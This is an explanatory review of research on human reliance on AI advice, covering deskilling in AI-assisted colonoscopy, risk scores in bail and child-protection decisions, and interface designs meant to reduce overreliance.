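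Other measures were more reassuring. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that fell just short of statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, didn't change, and doctors found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after. Margondai and colleagues note that critics find these results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

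Even if the AI did cause the fall, doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They might instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks. That habit may be quick to reverse, without the relearning that a lost skill requires.

### Replies and follow-up studies

In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a less worrying interpretation, which they called skill reallocation. If the AI reliably detects growths, a doctor can concentrate more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each finding. This becomes unsafe only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov warned that doctors who look for the AI's marks instead of growths will miss the flat ones that AI detects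 poorly.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate a hypothesis, and that the field now needs trials to test whether the effect is real. Sánchez, who reviewed the research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

A longer study from Japan points the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes how Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one hospital for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without AI did not decline after the AI arrived. Doctors who had started with a rate of at least 25% got better even without it, while those with lower rates neither improved nor declined. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the system, and none of the doctors were beginners. (The editorial wrongly suggests that the fall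 in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors.)

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in response to the Japanese data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the examinations without AI. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with tiny, harmless growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma, so the large difference may mean that sicker patients were more often examined without AI. In that case, the matching didn't make the two groups comparable, and the reassuring result is also less certain.

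None of this shows that the AI does harm while it is switched on. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies compared 42 American veterans' hospitals that received an AI device with 97 that did not. The device raised detection rates regardless of the doctor's skill (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Skill loss would matter when the system is unavailable, and for growths that it doesn't mark.

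Evidence from outside medicine is also mixed. Margondai and colleagues report that pilots who fly with a lot of automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation and working out what has gone wrong. People who habitually use satellite navigation show a steeper decline in spatial memory. But school pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. Generative AI could differ from a calculator because it takes over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but the early studies are small or only correlational.

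### When the unaided score moves

Working with an AI may lower a person's own accuracy, though this is unproven. If it does, the usual way of testing an AI is misleading. If the Polish centres had compared days with AI and days without it in early 2022, they would have seen a gain of 2.9 points (25.3% against 22.4%). Compared with the months before the AI arrived, the AI-assisted examinations show a loss of 3.1 points. If the doctors really had got worse, the second comparison would be the right one, and the AI would only have been making up for part of the accuracy they had lost. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such a decline might also have exaggerated the benefit of AI in some randomised trials.

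The earlier invented example illustrates this effect. A human who is right 85% of the time works with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and at typical rates of accepting advice, the pair is right 83.5% of the time. If the human gradually declines to 79% while the AI and the acceptance rates stay the same, the pair falls to 79.3%. A new test against unaided colleagues with the same history would then show a small gain from the advice, even though the pair is 4.2 points less accurate than when it started.

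A person who judges better than the AI can thus lose that lead even if the AI doesn't improve, and each later comparison makes the AI look more useful. People's own judgment can also get better. The Japanese endoscopists with high detection rates improved, and the students who estimated distances between capitals made better first guesses after receiving advice.

To find out which is happening, an organisation has to keep measuring how well people do without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance both with and without the AI, and scheduling regular work or simulations with it switched off so that people keep their skills. The unaided scores are most informative if the organisation also has scores from before it introduced the AI, or from similar staff who have never used it.

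## Judges and child-protection workers with risk scores

In most of the medical experiments, the doctors' answers did not affect any patient's treatment. Courts and child-protection agencies, however, use risk scores on real cases, and researchers have studied two places especially closely. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a score that was probably worse than the official using it had no detectable effect on the quality of decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers often overrode scores that a software fault had distorted. Both results suggest trained officials can resist bad advice, although the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

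### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

When police arrest someone in Dane County, a court official called a commissioner sets the terms for releasing them until their case is settled. A *signature bond* requires only a promise to return to court, while *cash bail* requires the person to deposit money first, and those who can't pay stay in jail.

The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It adds up points for age and nine facts drawn mainly from the criminal record, such as past convictions. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

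In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the score for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival and prosecutors could not influence them, so the split was as good as random. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family, none of which the score used.

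The most detailed analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. The commissioner's decisions matched the score's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. Seeing the score therefore turned almost a fifth of the potential disagreements into agreement, which is close to the rate at which people in the ten datasets described earlier accepted wrong advice.

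### Outcomes that nobody can see

In the group without scores, 30% of the people released on a signature bond committed a new crime, compared with 22% of those given cash bail. These rates don't show that the commissioner chose the wrong people, because some of those given cash bail were in jail, where they had little opportunity to commit a new crime or miss a court date. We can't tell whether cash bail was necessary, because nobody can observe what the people given it would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes we see.

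Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare decisions despite this. They count two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond followed by misconduct, which is visible. The other is needless cash bail, given to someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, which is not. Everyone who would have behaved falls into one of two groups:

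share who would behave = share who get a signature bond and behave + share who get needless cash bail

Random assignment makes the left-hand side the same with and without the score, apart from chance. If the first share on the right rises by one point when the commissioner sees the score, the second must fall by one point. So we know how much the score changed the amount of needless cash bail, even though we don't know how much there was.

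The table applies this to the trial's published counts. For new crimes, the share of defendants who got a signature bond and did not reoffend rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell by 1.1 points. Total mistakes therefore fell by 1.7 points, which differs from the sum of the two figures because of rounding.

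| Share of all cases, without score → with score | New crime | Missed court date | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then misconduct | 22.4% → 21.3% | 23.1% → 23.3% | 3.8% → 4.6% |
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 52.4% → 53.1% | 51.6% → 51.1% | 70.9% → 69.7% |
| Change in total mistakes, in points (95% interval) | −1.7 (−9.0 to 5.5) | +0.8 (−6.6 to 8.1) | +2.0 (−3.0 to 7.0) |

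Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant effect after adjusting for the characteristics of each case. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that this early research evaluated only one judge, so another official might have used the score differently.

The method also assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision, which may not be strictly true. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing at which the official announced, in front of the arrested man, a decision to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Hearing this could conceivably change how someone behaves, though probably not by much.

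### Was the score the weaker party?

The score never decided a case alone in the trial. If it had, its mistakes would have differed from the commissioner's only where the two disagreed. In 21% of the cases decided without the score, the commissioner ordered a signature bond where the score would have recommended cash bail, and we know how those people behaved. In another 9%, the commissioner ordered cash bail where the score would have recommended a signature bond, and we don't know how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate a range that covers every possibility for these unknown cases, and use cases from the other half of the trial to help narrow it.

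Following the score alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the commissioner ordered. The comparison of total mistakes depends on how bad needless cash bail is considered relative to a signature bond that goes wrong. If the two count equally, the commissioner was significantly better only for violent crime. The commissioner was also significantly better for missed court dates if needless cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad, and for new crimes if it counts as at least 1.78 times as bad, according to the final version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in 2025. The score was not significantly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

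So the score was probably weaker than the commissioner, but partly because it was stricter. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner alone ordered it in 25%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, cash bail reduces the expected number of mistakes only when the person is more likely than not to offend. Fewer than 6% of the people in the trial committed a violent crime, so on that measure, giving everybody a signature bond would almost certainly have led to fewer mistakes than following either the score or the commissioner.

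The second formula, which took account of the county's own policies, determined how strict the recommendations were, so a strict recommendation doesn't mean that the underlying score was worse than the commissioner at ranking people by risk. Separate evidence suggests that the score ranked them poorly. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the report on the full trial, found that people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it than people with low scores. But it doesn't report how well the commissioners would have ranked the same people.

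### Did the score do harm?

The trial found no harm, but it was too small to detect the harm we would expect. Suppose the score alone had a mistake rate 10 percentage points higher than the commissioner's, and the commissioner accepted a fifth of its opposing advice regardless of quality. The commissioner's mistake rate would then rise by 2 points, which is small compared with the trial's interval for new crimes, which is more than 14 points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the commissioner chose well which recommendations to override.

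In the larger full trial, the score again changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners ordered a signature bond in 45% of cases when they had the score and 58% when they did not. Across all risk levels, 28% of people committed a new crime in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it, which was not a significant difference. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either. Danser and colleagues conclude that the score caused no harm.

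However, crime rates are a blunt measure of these decisions. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the type of bond. If the score changed 6% of decisions, and those people were no easier to deter than anyone else, it would affect behaviour in about three cases per thousand. Neither an excellent score nor a terrible one could therefore have changed crime in Dane County much.

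### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a risk-scoring tool for the workers who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. The tool uses county records, such as past contact with child welfare and the courts, to give the family a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

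A fault sometimes made the software read entries in these records as zero and display the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers did between August 2016 and December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. A wrong score here means one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, though even a correctly calculated score could be wrong about the child.

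| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory mark, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory mark, displayed by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or should have been lower | about 30% |

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low but less good with scores that were too high, which they corrected for only in the top range. When they investigated families whose displayed score of 11–15 was too low, the county later provided services to more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. Workers therefore seem to have picked out families who needed help, instead of just investigating more families.

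The workers also knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, where it was still correct. A worker who saw a low score next to a long history of reports could easily have realised that something was wrong.

The results are less clear than they seem, because nobody assigned the faulty scores at random. Some scores changed on recalculation because the records had changed since the call, for instance when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator. An investigation can reveal such facts, so a few scores may look too low *because* the worker investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes rarely affected the score much.

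We also don't know what workers would have done without a score. They investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory mark, compared with about 45% of families overall. The mark may have caused some of these investigations, or the families may have looked worrying anyway.

Among families who should have had a mandatory mark, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from this that the low scores had no effect. But workers investigated 58% of these families before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. If the displayed score made no difference, it can't explain the rise. Perhaps workers learned from using the tool to take a family's history more seriously, even when the score didn't reflect it. Or the families with faulty scores may have differed from the others in ways the researchers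 couldn't see.

### Overrides, racial disparities and children's health

Critics worry that such tools will repeat the racial bias in past decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), drawing on an earlier study, reports that the Allegheny tool's decisions would have been racially biased on their own, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children after the tool was introduced. Both findings can be true, because workers with the tool could treat the two groups more equally than either the tool or unaided workers would.

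A smaller disparity doesn't prove that decisions improved, because workers could also achieve it by overriding correct scores. Overrides can also widen a disparity. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, in which judges overrode recommendations based on low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Grimon and Mills provide better evidence on whether a similar score helped children. They ran a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and for a random half of households they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. The score was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not take the new allegation into account. The teams looked at it in at least 73% of cases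 where it was available.

Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries (p = 0.068). An index that combined six signs of possible maltreatment in hospital records fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). These effects are modest and the records measure harm only indirectly, but the results are among the few in this field that come from random assignment and real outcomes.

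The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those who were not, rather than by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about family structure and recent changes. Advice may therefore improve decisions by changing what people look for in a case, even if they don't move towards the recommendation. The formula for gains and losses from opposing advice doesn't include this effect.

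Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because the law did not allow decisions based on the score alone.

### Why did these officials resist bad advice?

The Allegheny workers seem more resistant to wrong recommendations than doctors in planted-error experiments, partly because the studies used different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the 57% of wrong recommendations that workers followed with a figure of 66%, not with what unaided workers would have done. A doctor who followed 57% of wrong recommendations would seem to rely heavily on the AI. Jabbour and colleagues did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI.

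Several real differences could also matter, but freedom to override the advice is probably not one of them, because the doctors could ignore it too. Within Allegheny, workers corrected overly high scores mainly in the top range, where they often needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

Neither study measured trust, but weak trust in the tool would explain the Dane County results better than the Allegheny results. The Dane County commissioner accepted only about a fifth of opposing recommendations and showed no sign of accepting correct ones more often than incorrect ones. General distrust can't explain why the Allegheny workers responded differently to correct and faulty scores.

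The Allegheny workers must have used other information, since a wrong 13 looks the same as a correct one. But the doctors also had X-rays and patient histories, and the commissioner had the police officer's account, so having other information isn't enough by itself. It may matter whether the information exposes the particular error. The Allegheny fault left the correct history in a system that workers could open, while a doctor with an ambiguous X-ray has no such record to check.

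The workers' experience could also have helped. They had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well without that practice. Nobody has compared earlier and later hires in these data, so we can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of the records.

The kind of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in predictions about what people will do. They also cite a Maryland study in which judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh sentencing recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

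People who resist bad advice can also ignore good advice. If the Dane County score had been excellent, a commissioner who accepted a fifth of the recommendations that went against their own judgment would have lost most of its benefit. In Allegheny, workers chose not to investigate a third of the families with a mandatory mark, although high scores were usually calculated correctly. Some of those decisions were probably sensible, for instance if an investigator had visited recently. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report how many of the children later came to harm.

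## Changing what the human sees and when

Advice from a weaker AI does harm when people accept too many wrong recommendations for each right one. Designers have tried to prevent this by making people answer before they see the recommendation, forcing them to stop and think, or adding an explanation, a warning or a second opinion. In most experiments, these changes made people accept less advice, both right and wrong. That is enough to protect people whose accuracy the advice was lowering, but people gain from a weaker AI only if they choose well which advice to accept.

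### Less advice or better-chosen advice

An interface that halves people's acceptance of both right and wrong advice also halves the change in accuracy, according to the earlier formula for gains and losses from opposing advice. It therefore shrinks gains as well as losses. In the invented example, advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time lowers the accuracy of a human who is right 85% of the time and accepts advice at typical rates by about 1.5 percentage points. Halving both acceptance rates cuts the loss to 0.8 points. Halving only the rate for wrong advice turns the loss into a gain of 1.0 point.

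In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians accepted a lot of advice. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and 35.4% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. The ratio of these rates is 1.8, close to the 1.7 in the ten datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues, where people accepted only about half as much advice. With the weaker AI in the invented example, the physicians' rates would produce a loss of 2.3 points instead of 1.5. In the ten datasets, where the AI was usually stronger, they would produce a gain of 8.9 points instead of 4.5. Discouraging people from taking advice therefore makes sense only if the advisor is weak.

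Many experiments don't record what people thought before they saw the advice, but do report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. If a new interface helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right, the two effects cancel out at

break-even AI accuracy = gain when the AI is wrong / (gain when the AI is wrong + loss when the AI is right)

An interface that raises accuracy by 10 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right improves overall accuracy if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. This assumes that people respond to the AI in the same way regardless of how accurate it is.

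### Answering before seeing the advice

Hiding the recommendation until people have answered should keep it from anchoring their first judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI estimated the probability of each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw its output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional answer, which they could then revise.

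Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who first answered without it. The flag itself strongly affected what radiologists reported. Those who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings that the AI rated just below 60%, the threshold for a flag, and 48% of those just above, although the AI's estimates hardly differed. For those who first answered without it, the figures were 25% and 40%. Showing the flags early had little effect on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

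The effect on accuracy was small. On the findings where experts usually agree, answering first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. If these differences are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than 67% of the time, but with so few radiologists they could be due to chance. Answering first took about as long, at an average of 191 seconds per X-ray against 189, but the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful.

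They also hardly used the AI's output, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing it, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Answering first protected them from bad advice mainly because they then ignored nearly all advice. Ignoring it lost them some accuracy, since this AI was more accurate than they were, but would suit a radiologist whose AI is less accurate than they are.

A 2019 experiment shows a clearer benefit from answering first. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked almost 1,900 online workers to predict either whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, or whether borrowers would default. Each prediction's score was 1 minus its squared error, so a perfect prediction scored 1.

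| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the tool's prediction at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who answered first: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who answered first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who answered before seeing the tool's prediction did best, but much of their advantage was already present in those first answers, which account for 69% of the improvement over people without the tool for defendants and 75% for borrowers. They had apparently learned from the tool's predictions for earlier cases. That helps when the tool is better than its users, as it was here, but people might learn a weaker tool's mistakes.

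Answering before seeing the tool's prediction also narrowed a racial gap. When people saw the prediction immediately, the differences between their risk estimates and the prediction disadvantaged Black defendants by 2.3 percentage points relative to white defendants. The gap was 0.6 points when they answered first.

But people did not get better at judging the tool. Green and Chen tested five ways of presenting its predictions on both tasks. In nine of the ten combinations of presentation and task, people showed no tendency to rely on the tool more where it was more accurate. Telling people the outcome after each case lowered their scores compared with just showing the prediction. Once they had seen that each defendant either did or didn't offend, they made more extreme predictions. Feedback on single outcomes may be a poor way to teach people about probabilities.

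Giving a first answer doesn't always make people resist the AI's advice as much as the veterinary radiologists did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts recorded their own assessment and then moved about halfway toward the AI's, giving it an average weight of 0.51. They moved further under time pressure. The paper describes this shift as anchoring, though some of it may be sensible use of the advice.

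People accept less advice when they are more confident in their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds that a participant adopted the AI's answer by 42%. This tendency would help people choose which advice to accept if they are more confident when they are right, but it would hurt someone who is confidently wrong.

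### Forcing people to think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three interfaces meant to keep people from following the AI without much thought. The first made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The second showed the suggestion only when they asked for it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image.

The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion at once with a simple explanation, sometimes with its confidence too. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The figures for correct suggestions are calculated from the other two columns.

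| | All questions | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Simple explanations | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI got 49% right, so forced reflection undid less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions.

Forced reflection seemed to make people more selective about which advice they followed, not just less likely to follow it. Compared with no AI, right suggestions raised performance by 32 points with simple explanations and 27 with forced reflection, so people lost about 15% of the benefit. Wrong suggestions lowered performance by 41 points with simple explanations and 22 with forced reflection, so people avoided 46% of the harm. If people had only followed the AI less, both effects would have shrunk by the same proportion.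 The researchers did not test the small difference on right suggestions, so this conclusion depends on figures that could be a few points off.

Even so, neither kind of interface would have helped people with an AI less accurate than they were. By the same figures, people would be right about 44% of the time alone. An AI with simple explanations would have to be right 56% of the time before it improved their accuracy, and an AI with forced reflection would have to be right 45% of the time. The AI in the experiment easily passed both thresholds. For a human who is clearly better than the AI, forced reflection would reduce the loss in accuracy but would not produce a gain.

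Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forced-reflection designs, so the experiment doesn't show whether waiting, asking or answering first works best. With these designs, people who said they enjoy demanding mental work improved both at finding the right ingredient and at the whole task when the AI was wrong, while others improved only at finding the ingredient.

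Participants rated the forced-reflection designs as more complex. Those who enjoy mental effort also trusted and liked them less than the simple explanations, even though these participants benefited most. An employer who picks the interface staff say they prefer may therefore get the one that leads to more mistakes.

Reflection can also take the form of guided questions. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in predicting diabetes. Conversation with the AI is a less reliable safeguard. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), longer exchanges can help people use advice better than a fixed explanation does, but they can also lead people to follow the AI when it is wrong.

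### Explanations that persuade

Explanations made no difference on average in the 106 pooled experiments. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. In some groups, the AI gave only its answer and its confidence. In others, it also highlighted the words that supported its answer or gave a short argument for it. Each group had about 100 people.

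On the beer reviews, the AI scored 84% and people alone scored 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. The explanations mainly made people agree with the AI. On the beer reviews and law questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Explanations written by a person instead of the AI did no better. The researchers also tried giving people arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve. Doubting the AI isn't enough on a hard question, because people still have to find the right answer themselves.

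The book reviews, the task most relevant to a stronger human, were an exception. In a pilot, people alone were right 85% of the time, about the same as the AI's 84%. When the AI was wrong, showing explanations improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, and participants learned the right answer after each one, so they may have noticed that the AI was making obvious mistakes. 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions.

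But the advice helped little on the book reviews, because the AI was rarely right where people were wrong. Showing people its answer and confidence raised their accuracy by only 2.2% over working unaided. On the law questions, people and the AI were also about equally accurate (67% and 65% in a pilot), but the same kind of advice raised accuracy by 20%. The AI was often right on the law questions that people found hard. The overlap between human and AI errors affected how much the advice helped more than the explanations did.

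Newer experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to protect people from bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues found that showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced a biased model did not stop the model from making their decisions worse.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for injuries and disease in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations (57%), about as often as the qualified radiographers were without its help.

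Participants judged each image before and after seeing the heatmap. Their accuracy stayed at 49.2% when the AI was right and fell from 62.3% to 58.8% when the AI was wrong. This drop was not significant, but on examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly, from 65.9% to 57.6%.

Participants then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Their accuracy rose to 62.6% when the AI was right and fell to 57.5% when it was wrong, and was higher overall. The overall gain may not have come from the inaccurate AI's advice, because participants had by then seen all the images from the examination, whereas they had given their earlier answers one image at a time. A fracture can be invisible in one view and obvious in another. The researchers asked participants to judge all the images together before showing them the diagnosis, but left those answers out of the analysis, so the published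 figures can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of seeing more images.

Another approach is to have the AI organise the information without recommending anything, so that there is no wrong answer to follow. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tried this with urgent medical decisions. A summary alone did not significantly improve accuracy over no AI (p = 0.33), and adding a recommendation made no significant difference either (p = 0.15). The experiment doesn't establish which is better.

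### A traffic light for each recommendation

A warning could help people decide which advice to follow if it appears more often on wrong recommendations than on right ones. In the invented example, suppose a red light marks 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If the human ignores every recommendation marked red and treats the rest as usual, the loss of 1.5 points becomes a gain of 1.7. A light that marked right and wrong recommendations equally often would only shrink the loss.

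*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, tested such a warning with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test, and a rating for each recommendation. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

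A reminder of the AI's general accuracy is the same for every case, so it can mainly change how much advice people accept. The traffic light changes from case to case, so it could help them choose which advice to accept. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The trial's abstract gives one average for all six cases, so it doesn't show how the cues affected scores when the advice was right. If they had no effect on those cases, they raised scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 15 points. If they also led physicians to reject some sound advice, that gain must have been larger.

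The trial does not show whether the cues brought physicians back to their unaided level, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. A 7.6-point gain would make up about half of the 14-point difference between physicians given flawed advice and those given error-free advice in the same team's earlier trial. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the earlier one had no unaided group either.

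Planted errors may also make the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. ChatGPT didn't make these errors itself, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a real recommendation is wrong because the case is difficult, models from other companies may well make the same mistake and give it a green light. Physicians could then take the green light as independent confirmation, much as mammogram readers seem to have been reassured by a missing mark.

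### Asking someone else

A second opinion gives people a reason to question the first. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some saw only the AI's answer and others also saw another worker's answer. The researchers chose these other workers for how often they agreed with the AI.

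When second opinions came from the workers who agreed with the AI most often, participants followed wrong AI answers 12 percentage points less often but rejected right ones 6 points more often. At these rates, a second opinion would raise participants' accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, so the figures imply a drop in accuracy of about 1.6 points, but the researchers found no significant change.

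Overreliance fell even further when the second opinions came from the workers who disagreed with the AI most often, but those workers were bad at the task. Their rates of agreement with the AI imply that they were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the workers who agreed with it most often were right 72% of the time. A fall in overreliance can therefore come from bad advice against the AI and is not a sign of better judgement. People followed wrong AI answers less often even when the second opinion agreed with the AI, so seeing another opinion at all seems to have made them trust the AI less.

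The second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same second opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's answer.

In the last experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Just over a third did. Lu and colleagues compared 31 who asked for opinions from the better workers with 31 similar people who had no such option. Those who asked followed wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, and did not reject significantly more correct answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%).

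This pattern is promising because people could ask for help when they doubt the AI. But they asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong, and people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't in ways the researchers couldn't match for. Among everyone who had the option, whether or not they used it, the only clear changes were that they followed the AI less and rejected more of its right answers.

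None of these experiments tested people working without AI, so they can't show whether a second opinion brings people back to their unaided accuracy. Always showing a second opinion also took more time when the two opinions often differed, but offering one on request did not.

The table compares the designs. Unless otherwise noted, effects are changes in accuracy relative to seeing the AI's advice without the added feature.

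| Design | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first (Fogliato and colleagues) | 2 points lower | 4 points higher | No extra time, but users found the AI less useful | Weak: 19 specialists with a stronger AI |
| Answer first (Green and Chen) | Higher score over all cases together | Higher score over all cases together | Two answers per case | Good for online workers with a stronger tool |
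| Forced reflection, compared with simple explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | About 5 points lower | 19 points higher, but 22 below no AI | More complex, and a 30-second wait in one version | Moderate: has an unaided group, but a simulated AI |
| Explanations, compared with confidence alone (Bansal and colleagues) | Higher on beer reviews and law questions | Lower on those two tasks, higher on book reviews | More to read | Good for online workers, with no overall gain |
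| Heatmap, compared with no AI (Rainey and colleagues) | No change | 3.5 points lower, not significant | An extra image to check | Weak: fixed order and no control group |
| Reminder and traffic light (*Mitigating Automation Bias*) | 7.6 points higher over all cases together | 7.6 points higher over all cases together | Three more models to run | Moderate: randomised, but planted errors and no unaided group |
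| Second opinion always shown (Lu and colleagues) | 6 points lower | 12 points higher | Another advisor and sometimes more time | Good for online workers, but no unaided group |
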